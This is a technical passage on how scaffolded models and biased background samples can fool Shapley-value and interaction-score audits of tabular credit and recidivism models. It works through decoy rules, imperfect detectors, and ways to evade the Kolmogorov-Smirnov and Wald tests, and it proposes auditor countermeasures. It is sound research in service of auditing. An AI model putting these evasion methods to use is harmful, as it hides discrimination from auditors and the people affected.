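SII treats the two members of a pair as one feature, which leaves $n-1$ items to shuffle. The merged feature comes last with probability $1/(n-1)$, so each pair gains $d/(n-1)$. Shapley-Taylor shuffles all the features separately, and a pair gains $d$ only if its two members occupy the last two positions, which happens with probability $2/(n(n-1))$.

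If the background consists of real records, the scaffold probably applies the biased rule to them when the explainer submits them unmodified. The value of the empty coalition then changes too, by the mean difference $e$ between $f$ and $h$ over the background rows. A single feature's contribution subtracts $v(\emptyset)$, so its Shapley value loses $e/n$. A pair's discrete derivative adds $v(\emptyset)$, so its SII gains $e/(n-1)$. The formulas for the other indices give these amounts (a calculation):

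| Score | Added by the full input | Added by real background rows |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $d/n$ | $-e/n$ |
| SII or k-SII pair | $d/(n-1)$ | $e/(n-1)$ |
| Shapley-Taylor pair | $2d/(n(n-1))$ | $2e/n$ |
| Faith-Shap pair | $6d/(n(n+1))$ | $6e/(n(n+1))$ |

With real background rows, each feature's Shapley value therefore gains a uniform offset of $(d-e)/n$, and each pair's SII gains one of $(d+e)/(n-1)$. Tsai and colleagues list linearity among the properties of SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, and k-SII inherits it from SII, so the offsets add to the decoy rule's scores.

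The equal shares also follow from Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that Shapley values divide each joint effect evenly among the features involved. A jump that appears only when all $n$ features are present is a joint effect of all of them, so each feature gets $1/n$ of it. The pair offsets differ between indices because the indices divide such effects differently. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes how SII, Shapley-Taylor and k-SII divide them.

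The offset shrinks as the number of features grows. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja count 7 features in COMPAS, 25 in German Credit and 100 in Communities and Crime. For a yes/no model with $d=1$ and $e=0$, the offsets would be (a calculation):

| Features | Shapley value | SII or k-SII pair | Shapley-Taylor pair | Faith-Shap pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.107 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
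| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

With 25 features, an auditor who looked at one SII pair would see an offset of only 0.042. But the offsets of all 300 pairs add up to 12.5, even though the model's output never exceeds 1. To make its scores add up correctly, k-SII cancels this excess by shifting every single-feature score by −0.46. Shapley-Taylor doesn't shift the single-feature scores, because its pair offsets already add up to exactly 1.

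These figures describe exact scores, and estimates can look much less regular. In permutation sampling, each shuffle assigns all of $d$ to the pair in the last two positions. With ten features and 20 shuffles, at most 20 of the 45 pairs would show any of the offset, and an auditor could mistake those for real interactions.

### Averages over a group

An auditor interested in discrimination may average the scores over one group, as in the audit described earlier. Suppose the decoy rule copies one feature that has the same distribution in this group as in the background. The decoy's own effects on the Shapley values then average to zero. Only the offset remains, and its average is

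$$\frac{\text{group's mean output}-\text{background's mean output}}{n}$$

for each feature (a calculation, assuming that the scaffold applies the biased rule to real background rows). The scaffold leaves the gap between the two averages in plain sight but divides it equally among the features. With 25 features, the sensitive one would receive 4 per cent of a gap for which it is entirely responsible.

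Averaging pair scores across applicants can hide even this. Suppose the explained records come from the group for which the biased rule always predicts 1, and the background rows come from the group for which it always predicts 0. If the decoy rule predicts 1 for half of each group, $d$ averages ½ and $e$ is −½. The SII offset is proportional to $d+e$, so it averages to zero, as does Faith-Shap's. Individual applicants would still show offsets, some positive and some negative. Auditors who want to use pair scores to detect a scaffold should therefore keep each applicant's scores as well as the averages.

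### A four-feature example

An example model has four binary features: a sensitive feature $r$, a decoy feature $u$, and two others, $a$ and $b$. The biased rule outputs $r$ and the decoy rule outputs $u$, so neither uses $a$ or $b$. The applicant has $r=1$ and $u=0$. The background contains every combination of feature values equally often, so both rules average ½ on it and $e=0$.

Without a scaffold, $v(S)$ is 1 if the coalition $S$ contains $r$ and ½ otherwise. Under all four indices, $r$ scores ½, and every other feature and every pair scores 0.

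Now add an ideal scaffold, whose detector recognises every hybrid input. (No real detector could do this when every combination of values is equally common, a problem taken up below.) The value of the full coalition is still 1. Every other coalition follows the decoy rule, which gives 0 if the coalition contains $u$ and ½ if it does not. On its own, the decoy rule would give $u$ a score of −½ and everything else 0. Since $d=1$, the offset adds ¼ to each Shapley value and 1/3 to each pair's SII:

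| Score | No scaffold | Scaffold, SII | Scaffold, k-SII | Scaffold, Shapley-Taylor | Scaffold, Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $u$ | 0 | −1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | −0.7 |
| $a$ and $b$, each | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Each of the six pairs | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.3 |

In the Shapley values (the SII column), $r$ no longer stands out. It ties with $a$ and $b$, which have no influence on either rule. Its k-SII and Faith-Shap scores are negative, which would mean that $r=1$ lowered the output, when in fact it alone determined that output.

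The pair scores do look odd. According to every index, the features in each of the six pairs reinforce each other, although neither rule contains an interaction. The scores are correct for the scaffold as a whole, because it uses the biased rule only when all four values come from the same person. But the three pairs that include $r$ score the same as the three that don't, so the auditor can't tell from the table which feature the developer wanted to hide.

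A scaffold can hide a real interaction in the same way. Suppose the biased rule outputs 1 only if $r$ and $a$ are both 1, as they are for this applicant. Without a scaffold, the pair $r$–$a$ has an SII of ¼ and the other five pairs score 0. If the scaffold also applies the biased rule to the unmodified background rows, $e$ is ¼ − ½ = −¼, and the offset for each pair is (1 − ¼)/3 = ¼. All six pairs now score ¼, so the interaction no longer stands out.

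### Decoys that combine two features

The XOR decoy behaves differently because it contains an interaction itself. Suppose both decoy features are 1 for the applicant, so the decoy rule outputs 0. In the background, each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The decoy rule then averages ½ if a coalition contains at most one of the two features, and falls to 0 only if it contains both.

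For the decoy rule alone, each feature has a Shapley value of −¼, because it causes the drop of ½ when it joins the coalition after the other. The pair's discrete derivative is $0-½-½+½=-½$, whatever other features are present. An auditor who computes pair scores will see the decoy as an interaction. k-SII assigns the whole effect to the pair and gives the two features individual scores of 0.

The offset partly masks this. With $r$, $a$, $b$ and two decoy features, $n$ is 5. If $d=1$ and $e=0$, each SII pair gains ¼, so the decoy pair scores −¼ and the other nine pairs +¼, which differ only in sign. Shapley-Taylor separates the decoy pair more clearly, with −0.4 against +0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.3 against +0.2.

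An auditor who finds a strong interaction between two features with no obvious bearing on the decision has reason to ask about it. An auditor would immediately question an interaction between the synthetic features used in the published experiments. A decoy built from the size and duration of a loan would be harder to challenge, because lenders have ordinary reasons to consider the two together.

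The split into two features also helps explain the lower success rates against SHAP. Slack and colleagues attribute these rates to efficiency, because when no single feature accounts for most of the total, other features tend to receive a share. In the calculation, when the two rules disagree, a single decoy feature scores ½ − 1/$n$ in absolute terms, each XOR feature scores ¼ − 1/$n$, and the sensitive feature scores 1/$n$.

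With seven features, the sensitive feature's 0.143 is well below a single decoy's 0.357 but above an XOR feature's 0.107. With nine, the XOR features would score slightly higher than the sensitive feature. The offset could therefore explain some of the failures on COMPAS, but not those on Communities and Crime, where 1/$n$ is only 0.01. Missed hybrids are a more likely cause there.

### Imperfect detectors

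Suppose the detector misses a fixed share $p$ of hybrid inputs, whichever features the explainer has replaced. The scaffold applies the biased rule to those inputs, and its value function becomes a mixture:

$$v(S)=(1-p)\,v_{\text{ideal}}(S)+p\,v_f(S)$$

where $v_{\text{ideal}}$ belongs to the ideal scaffold and $v_f$ to the biased rule without a scaffold. Every score mixes in the same proportions. In the four-feature example with $p=0.2$, $r$ rises from 0.25 to 0.30, $a$ and $b$ fall to 0.20, and each pair's SII falls from 0.33 to 0.27. The steady change fits the finding that SHAP loses sight of race gradually as detectors improve.

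First place in the ranking is less sensitive to missed hybrids when there are many features. With 100 features and a single decoy, the sensitive feature regains first place only when the detector misses about 49 per cent of hybrids, if the two rules disagree on the explained input. With an XOR decoy, a calculated miss rate of 32 per cent is enough. An XOR scaffold therefore needs a better detector, which would explain its weaker results on Communities and Crime even without the offset.

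False alarms have the opposite effect. If the detector classifies the real applicant as artificial, the scaffold applies the decoy rule to the full coalition, and that contribution to the offset disappears. The explanation then describes the decoy rule, which also determined the decision, so an auditor who samples such an applicant finds no evidence of the biased rule.

Real detectors miss some hybrids more often than others. Replacing one of two strongly correlated features tends to produce an implausible record, while replacing an unrelated feature may leave an ordinary one. Symmetry would keep the offset uniform if both the miss rate and the gap between the two rules on missed hybrids depended only on how many features the explainer had replaced. When the miss rate also depends on which features were replaced, the offset differs between features and between pairs.

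Some hybrids are impossible to recognise. If the explainer replaces only an applicant's sex, and the background person has the same sex, the hybrid is identical to the applicant's own record, so a deterministic model must return the same output for both. Slack and colleagues allow for such cases by labelling a hybrid as artificial only if it does not already occur in the data.

The four-feature example can include this limit. Keep $r$ and $u$ binary, independent and evenly split in the background, but let $a$ and $b$ be exact amounts, such as income and savings, that no background row shares with the applicant. Assume a detector that recognises every hybrid except exact copies of the applicant or of a background row. Compared with the decoy rule alone, the scaffold then adds 1 to the value of the full coalition, ½ to $\{r,a,b\}$ and $\{u,a,b\}$, and ¼ to $\{a,b\}$, $\{r\}$, $\{u\}$ and $\{r,u\}$.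 The other coalitions do not change. The formulas give the following scores (a calculation):

| Score | Detector recognises every hybrid | Detector misses exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| $u$ | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| $a$ and $b$, each | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| SII of $r$–$u$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| SII of $r$ or $u$ with $a$ or $b$ | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| SII of $a$–$b$ | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The missed copies make $r$ slightly less prominent. When the explainer replaces $r$ and happens to draw the same value, the output doesn't change, so $r$ appears to matter less. The pair $a$–$b$ moves far ahead of the others because the detector uses both features, although neither rule uses either one. If income and savings come from different people, the detector always recognises the input as artificial, so the model never applies the biased rule.

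In this case, an interaction explainer would point the auditor to the features that the detector relies on. The single-feature scores show the same signal only faintly, with 0.29 for $a$ and $b$ against 0.21 for $r$. The strength of such a pair's interaction in practice would depend on which combinations of values a trained detector treats as implausible, but the published experiments measure only the detector's overall accuracy.

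## Biased background samples and interaction scores

In biased background sampling, the company leaves its model unchanged and chooses which background rows supply values for absent features. Interaction explainers use these rows exactly as SHAP does, so the company can shrink a pair's score the same way. Hiding a sensitive feature in a full set of pair scores is harder, because rows that shrink one score often increase another.

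### How the company chooses its rows

In the attack by Laberge and colleagues, the company draws the inputs to be explained at random from one group, such as women, and manipulates only the background rows, which come from the other group.

The crudest way to cheat is to draw many random samples of men and submit the one that gives sex the smallest score. This barely lowers the score, because almost every large random sample gives a score close to the true one. A more effective way is to favour men who would each give sex a small score if they were the only background row.

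To avoid an obviously skewed sample, the company also limits the Wasserstein distance between the outputs on its selection and those on the full data. This is the smallest average amount by which the outputs in one set would have to change to match the other set. The company chooses the selection probabilities that minimise

$$\text{size of the sensitive score}+\lambda\times\text{Wasserstein distance}$$

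A small $\lambda$ hides more of the score but makes the selection easier to notice.

### The auditor's tests

The auditor in this scenario runs two tests on each group's rows. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the supplied rows with an equally large random draw from the full list of outputs. For every possible threshold, it takes the share of outputs at or below the threshold in each set, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The Wald test compares means:

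$$\frac{\text{mean output on the supplied rows}-\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs for the whole group. For a random sample, this ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

The auditor runs two tests on each of two groups, so there are four chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, the auditor raises an alarm only if at least one of the four p-values is below 1.25 per cent. When Laberge and colleagues tried this on samples that had not been manipulated, they found false alarms in 3.8 to 5.0 per cent of cases.

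The company also knows the auditor's tests. Before it commits to a set of selection probabilities, it draws 100 trial samples, runs the tests on them and rejects the set if it would be detected too often.

### Results for single features

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with $M=200$ on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models (another kind of tree ensemble). The table shows how much the attacks typically reduced the sensitive feature's score, alongside the gap in average output that the auditor was trying to explain.

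| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Gap between groups | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.11–0.12 | about 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | Age | 0.10–0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult Income (US census records) | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | 0.50–0.54 | about 50% |

The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The attacks' success varied between models, reaching 90 per cent at best on the Adult and Communities data. In one Adult example, gender moved from the most negative score to the sixth most negative.

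These results show that the two tests are not enough against a company that has prepared for them, but it remains unclear whether the same samples would pass a test the company had not anticipated.

An earlier method altered the background rows themselves. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) used a genetic algorithm to distort partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature. They believed they were the first to manipulate explanations with a genetic algorithm. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) then manipulated SHAP by perturbing tabular data from healthcare and finance.

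According to Laberge and colleagues, the genetic algorithm starts with many candidate backgrounds, swaps feature values between them, adds small amounts of noise and keeps the candidates that give the sensitive feature the smallest scores. It needs only a score from the explainer, so it could target a pair's interaction score as easily as a Shapley value. But the swaps and noise do not account for correlations between features, so they can produce records of people who could not exist. The objective also does not keep the new background close to the original.

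In the comparison by Laberge and colleagues, the auditor's tests soon detected the genetic algorithm on the Marketing and Communities data. They detected it less often on Adult, but the largest reductions there were only about 15 per cent, even after two and a half hours. Selecting real rows worked better on all four datasets. Although Laberge and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, the genetic algorithm's weakness follows from its design, because the rows it alters can give outputs that real rows seldom produce.

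### Why the method works on pair scores

Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, treat each background row as a separate game with its own value function, $v^{(m)}(S)=f(x_S,z^{(m)}_{N\setminus S})$. The value function for the whole sample is the average of these. An interaction index adds and subtracts values of $v$ with fixed weights, so the score for the whole sample is also an average over rows:

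$$I_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}I_{ij}^{(m)}$$

Here $I_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the pair's score when row $m$ is the entire background. If the company selects some rows more often than others, the expected score is a weighted average of the same per-row scores. To hide one pair, the company can replace the Shapley values in the objective with these per-row scores and leave the rest unchanged.

The per-row scores do not take much computation. A company that has computed exact Shapley values row by row already has the model outputs it needs to score pairs of features. For tree models, Laberge and Pequignot extend their fast algorithm to Shapley-Taylor scores, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) does the same for a wider family of interaction indices.

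The more a pair's score varies between background rows, the more a company can change it. If a row has the same value as the applicant for a feature, replacing that feature changes nothing, so every pair that includes the feature scores zero for that row. A pair's score therefore comes entirely from rows that differ from the applicant in both features, which may be a small part of the sample.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, hold that the background distribution defines what is being measured. One of their examples shows how strongly a pair's score can depend on it. The model outputs the XOR of three yes/no features, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. When all eight combinations are equally common in the background, each pair has an SII of size ¼. (They score the model's squared error instead of its output, which gives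 the same size here.)

Suppose the explained input is (0,0,0). Seven of the eight possible background rows give the first two features a pair score of zero. The remaining row, (1,1,0), gives −2, so the average over all eight is −¼. The other two pairs each get their score from a single row in the same way, one from (1,0,1) and the other from (0,1,1). A company could replace these three kinds of row with more copies of (0,0,0), and all three pair scores would become zero. The model outputs 0 on every row involved, so neither of the auditor's tests would detect the change.

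### When hiding a feature exposes a pair

Suppose a model approves only men with high incomes, so $f=s\times h$, where $s$ is 1 for a man and $h$ is 1 for a high income. The explanation is for a woman with a high income, $(0,1)$, whom the model rejects. The background sample consists of type A men, who have low incomes, $(1,0)$, and type B men, who have high incomes, $(1,1)$.

With A as the only background row, the values of $v$ for the coalitions $\emptyset$, $\{s\}$, $\{h\}$ and $\{s,h\}$ are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The Shapley value of $s$ is −½ and the pair scores −1. With B, the values are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so $s$ scores −1 and the pair scores 0. If a share $w$ of the background is of type A, then

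$$\phi_s=-1+\frac w2,\qquad I_{sh}=-w$$

| Share of low-income men, $w$ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of $s$ | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value of $h$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pair score | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Single score of $s$ in k-SII | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean output on the background | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A company that adds low-income men to the sample can halve the Shapley value of $s$, but the interaction score of sex and income grows in magnitude twice as fast as the Shapley value shrinks. This happens because the woman is disadvantaged by sex but advantaged by income compared with a low-income man, and the model uses the two features in combination. In k-SII, the individual score of $s$ can be zero, and the pair's score is then −1.

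The display partly determines how visible the pair is. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) arranges interaction scores in a square matrix and splits each pair's score equally between two cells. The pair in this example would appear as $-w/2$ in both, so an auditor who looked at only one cell would see half the interaction.

In this example, the selection also changes the outputs on the background. Suppose half the men in the full dataset have low incomes and the company supplies 200 rows. By calculation, the Wald test allows at most 117 low-income men in the sample. With 117, the Shapley value of $s$ shrinks in magnitude only from −0.75 to about −0.71, while the pair's score grows in magnitude from −0.5 to −0.585.

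With a different model, the outputs may not reveal the manipulation. Suppose the model approves anyone who is a man or has a high income. It approves all men, so the company can swap low-income men for high-income men in the background sample without affecting either test. If low-income men make up a share $w$ of the sample, then for a high-income woman $\phi_s$ is $-w/2$ and the pair's score is $w$. Replacing all of the low-income men brings both to zero.

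The auditor, however, is explaining a group of women. For a low-income woman, whom this model rejects, removing the low-income men shrinks $\phi_s$ from −0.75 to −0.5 but moves the pair's score from −0.5 to −1. If half the women have low incomes, the averages are (a calculation):

| Background | Average Shapley value of $s$ | Average pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the men have low incomes | −0.5 | 0 |
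| No men have low incomes | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The company has halved the sensitive feature's score without affecting the tests, but it has also created a large average interaction between sex and income. In the unbiased sample, this average is zero because the scores of the two kinds of women cancel out. An auditor who computed only Shapley values would miss the interaction, and one who saw it would still need to work out whether it came from the model or from the choice of rows.

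### Hiding several scores at once

With ten features, the sensitive one has its own score and nine pairwise interaction scores. Each background row therefore contributes a list of ten numbers, and the company has to shrink all ten averages with a single set of selection probabilities. It can bring every score to zero only if some weighted average of the lists is zero in all ten places, meaning that zero lies in their convex hull.

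*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition of this kind for a different attack, in which a company selects rows to improve a fairness statistic. If the target is a weighted average of the per-row values with all weights positive, and those values are not linearly redundant, exactly one reweighting of the rows reaches the target with the least change to the data, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The theorem works for any number of targets, so a company could target zero for ten interaction scores at once. The theorem does not guarantee that the change will be small enough to escape notice.

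The condition fails if some fixed combination of the scores has the same sign for every row, because no average can then bring that combination to zero. In the example with $f=s\times h$, the Shapley value of $s$ is negative for both kinds of men, so no mixture of them can bring its average to zero. In the XOR example, the three pair scores can all reach zero.

The only published attempt to shrink several scores at once targeted the scores of single features. Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender, relationship and marital status together on the Adult data, because values such as "wife" reveal gender. They minimised the sum of the three scores' absolute values for three random forests and three XGBoost models. Two of the scores shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. They call these results preliminary.

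Part of the reason may be efficiency, which requires the Shapley values to add up to the gap between the groups, about −0.19 on Adult. The company can't change this gap without changing the outputs that the auditor tests, so whatever it removes from one feature has to reappear in others. Plain SII pair scores have no fixed total of this kind, as the XOR example shows.

The pair scores of the sensitive feature do have a constraint of their own in this audit. Put the other features in a random order and insert $s$ at the start. Each time $s$ moves one place later, past some feature $j$, its effect on the output changes by the pair's discrete derivative. Moving $s$ from first place to last adds up all these changes, and averaging over all orders gives each pair exactly its SII:

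$$\sum_{j\neq s}I_{sj}=\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{s\})\big]-\big[v(\{s\})-v(\emptyset)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the applicant with a copy of her record with only the sex changed. If sex has two possible values and every background row describes a man, all rows produce the same copy. The choice of men then can't affect the first bracket, only the second.

The second bracket is the average effect of changing the sex of the men in the background to female. A company can bring this average close to zero by choosing men whose outputs would not change. But the pair scores of $s$ must then add up to the full effect of sex on the applicant's own output. In the example with $f=s\times h$, the two parts are $-1+w$ and $-w$, which add up to −1 for every $w$.

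This calculation holds for any model, including one with interactions between three or more features. A company could still split the effect into many small parts. With ten features and a total effect of −1, the second bracket and the nine pair scores could each be −0.1.

An auditor can also measure the first bracket directly by changing the sex in each woman's explained record and querying the model again. This check doesn't use the background rows. It could still mislead the auditor, because the company also supplies the explained records and the model could be a scaffold.

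### Why more coalitions do not strengthen the tests

Suppose an auditor has 200 background rows and ten features. Evaluating every coalition for one applicant produces 204,601 outputs, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wald tests for the background use only the 200 outputs from unmodified rows. The other outputs come from hybrids of those rows and the applicant. If the company left low-income men out of the background sample, these hybrids cannot recover the missing records.

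Treating the 204,601 outputs as independent observations would also be wrong, because the precision of the Wald test depends on $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of rows. When half the outputs in the full data are 1 and half are 0, the mean of a 200-row sample can be off by a calculated 0.088 before the test flags it. Halving that margin takes 800 rows, however many coalitions the auditor evaluates.

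Hybrids can contain evidence of a biased selection, but the auditor needs something to compare them with. Take the model that approves anyone who is a man or has a high income. It outputs 1 for every man, whichever men the company picks. If the explainer changes their sex to female, the model approves only those with high incomes, and the mean output is $1-w$. This mean is ½ for an honest sample and 1 for the manipulated one. The auditor cannot tell that 1 is wrong, because the full list of outputs does not include those for the altered records.

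The auditor could also ask the company for that list, which would give the model's output for each man in the dataset with his recorded sex changed. It would reveal no more of his features than the list the company has already agreed to share. The same tests could then check the second bracket in the formula above by comparing the altered outputs on the supplied rows with those on the full data. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it depends on the company producing the list honestly.

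### How much scores vary by chance

Explanations also vary somewhat between random samples of 100 background rows, even when nobody has manipulated the samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this by explaining the same predictions five times with different random background samples. The table shows how often the most important feature differed between two runs, for a neural network and 100 background rows.

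| Dataset | Runs that disagree on the top feature |
|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% |

The query budget covered all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so most of the variation on that dataset probably comes from the choice of background rows. The three most important features differed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 rows and still differed in 19 per cent with 1,600.

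The scores usually changed only a little, but when several features have similar scores, a small shift can reorder them. A sensitive feature's drop from first place is therefore weak evidence of manipulation compared with a large change in its score. To measure that change, an auditor has to compare the score with scores from other random samples, because repeating an exact calculation on the supplied rows gives the same scores every time.

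A stable explanation can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing random rows with cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more closely. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the scores from cluster centres were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-training-data scores as the scores from random rows were.

These measurements cover Shapley values for individual predictions, but not how much pair scores vary or how stable an average over 200 applicants would be. In the example with $f=s\times h$ and equal numbers of both kinds of men, a random sample of 100 rows gives the Shapley value a standard error of 0.025, or 3 per cent of its size, and the pair score a calculated standard error of 0.05, or 10 per cent of its size. An auditor who applied the normal range for Shapley values to pair scores could therefore mistake chance variation for manipulation.

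Explainers can reduce some of this noise. A pair's discrete derivative combines four values of $v$, and Aghilar and colleagues evaluate all four on the same background rows instead of drawing new rows for each. They prove that this lowers the variance if neighbouring coalitions have sufficiently similar errors. Using the same rows does not correct a biased selection, because all four values then have the same bias.

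### Larger samples and better access

The more rows a sample has, the less room the company has to manipulate it. Lafargue and colleagues studied this with the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower of two groups' approval rates by the higher. The ratio is 1 when the rates are equal, and regulators often require at least 0.8. Lafargue's team ran seven statistical tests, some on the outcomes alone and others on the features as well, and looked for the highest ratio a manipulated sample could reach while passing all of them.

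| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% of the data | Highest undetected, 20% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

On Adult, doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 people halved the improvement a company could make without being caught. On the income data, a biased model could still pass the 0.8 threshold with the larger sample of 4,000. These figures don't apply directly to interaction scores, because the attack targets a simpler statistic, but the company has the same control over the rows.

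Tests on the features could catch selections that leave the outputs unchanged. In the XOR example, half the manipulated background consists of copies of (0,0,0), which made up an eighth of the original data. In Laberge and colleagues' setup, the auditor can't run such a test, because the company shares the full dataset's outputs but not its features. Lafargue and colleagues instead assume a supervisory authority with access to everything.

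They advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. An auditor who already has a numbered list of outputs could pick 200 entries at random and request those records. The company would reveal no more records than before, and the auditor could check that the model's output on each one matched the list.

If the model consists of decision trees, computing time is a weak argument for a small background sample. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports computing Shapley values for 3 million rows against a background of 5 million rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The same software also computes Shapley interaction values, but that timing does not cover them. If privacy rules prevent the company from handing over its data, a regulator could run the calculation on the company's premises with every row in the background, so the company could not choose a biased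 sample.

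## What interaction scores can reveal that Shapley values cannot

Shapley values and interaction scores summarize the same value function $v$ in different ways. Whether an auditor learns more from pair scores therefore depends on how manipulating the model or the background sample changes $v$.

Some manipulations leave $v(S)$ the same for every coalition, so scores of every order also stay the same, and computing more of them does not help. Others change $v$ in a way that cancels out in the Shapley values. Some interaction score must then change, although it may belong to a group of three or more features. A manipulation can also change both Shapley values and interaction scores, as an attack must to shrink a sensitive feature's Shapley value.

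### The smallest example

In a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, suppose a manipulation adds $c$ to $v(\{a\})$ and $v(\{b\})$ but leaves $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{a,b\})$ unchanged. The contribution of $a$ rises by $c$ when it joins first and falls by $c$ when it joins second, because $b$ alone has a higher value. The Shapley value of $a$ is the average of these two contributions, so it does not change, and the same is true for $b$. The pair's discrete derivative subtracts both single-feature values, so it changes by $-2c$. With only two features, all four indices use this derivative as the pair's score.

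The three approval rules differ in exactly this way. Each step, from "both" to the points system and then to "either", raises each single-feature value by ½, while the pair's score falls from 1 to 0 to −1.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give a case that involves discrimination. An admissions model computes $f=g+t-2gt$, where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $t$ is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits anyone with a positive score. In department 1, men score 2 and women score 0, so only men get in. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the explanation for a woman in that department starts from these values:

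| Coalition | $\emptyset$ | gender | department | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both Shapley values are 0, although a man in her place would have been admitted. This model differs from one that outputs 0 for everyone as in the example above with $c=1$, so the pair's interaction score is −2.

The cancellation depends on which applicants the auditor examines. By calculation, gender has a Shapley value of 0 for men in department 1 as well, but 2 for women and −2 for men in the other department. An auditor who computed Shapley values for applicants to both departments would find the bias without any pair scores.

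### How much pair scores leave out

With ten features and a fixed $v(\emptyset)$, the other 1,023 values of $v$ can vary freely. The Shapley values reduce them to 10 numbers, so $v$ can change in 1,013 independent ways without changing any Shapley value. An order-2 explanation has 55 numbers, which still leaves 968 independent ways to change $v$ without changing the explanation.

Grabisch (2015) shows in *Bases and transforms of set functions* that two value functions with the same Shapley values and the same $v(\emptyset)$ can differ only in their interactions of order two or higher. His formulas for three features imply that adding $c$ to the value of each single feature and subtracting $c$ from the value of each pair leaves both the Shapley values and every pair's SII unchanged. The calculation in the table compares this manipulation with another, which adds $c$ to the value of each pair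 and changes nothing else.

| Change in score | $+c$ for single features, $-c$ for pairs | $+c$ for pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII or Faith-Shap, single feature | 0 | $c/2$ |
| SII, k-SII or Faith-Shap, pair | 0 | $-c/2$ |
| Shapley-Taylor, single feature | $c$ | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, pair | $-c$ | 0 |
| SII of all three features | $6c$ | $-3c$ |

Of the order-2 scores, the first manipulation changes only Shapley-Taylor, and the second changes all except Shapley-Taylor. An auditor who chose Shapley-Taylor and one of the other indices in advance would have noticed either manipulation, given unmanipulated scores to compare with.

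A single index determines $v$ only if the auditor has its scores for groups of every size. For SII, the reason lies in a formula from Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

Here $a(T)$ is the Möbius transform, as in the Faith-Shap formula. A pair's score is its own $a$, plus half the $a$ of every triple that contains it, plus a third of the $a$ of every group of four that contains it, and so on. An auditor with only pair scores cannot separate these terms.

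An auditor with scores of every order can recover $v$ by starting with the full group and working down to smaller ones, a method that requires the highest-order scores. The score of the full group is $a(N)$. The score of a group $T$ of $n-1$ features is $a(T)$ plus half of $a(N)$, so subtracting that half gives $a(T)$. Continuing downwards yields $a(T)$ for every group, and adding up the values for all groups inside a coalition $S$, together with $v(\emptyset)$, gives $v(S)$.

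Combining differently weighted indices gets there sooner. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, counts how much an auditor could learn from every possible weighting of coalitions by size, instead of from one index. At order 1 these weightings include the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. For ten features, his formula gives the right-hand column:

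| Maximum order | Numbers from one index | Independent numbers from all size weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91 |
| 2 | 55 | 336 |
| 3 | 175 | 711 |
| 4 | 385 | 981 |
| 5 | 637 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Some simple changes can't be detected even by using all the single-feature weightings together. In one of Fried's examples, the pairs $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ each add 1 to the value of any coalition that contains them, while $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ each subtract 1. Each feature belongs to one pair that adds 1 and one that subtracts 1, so the effects cancel and no single-feature score changes. The four pair scores, however, are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

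Fried also proves that a change must depend on at least six features to stay hidden from all weightings up to pairs, and that six are enough. Three features are enough to hide a change from SII alone, as the table of manipulations shows.

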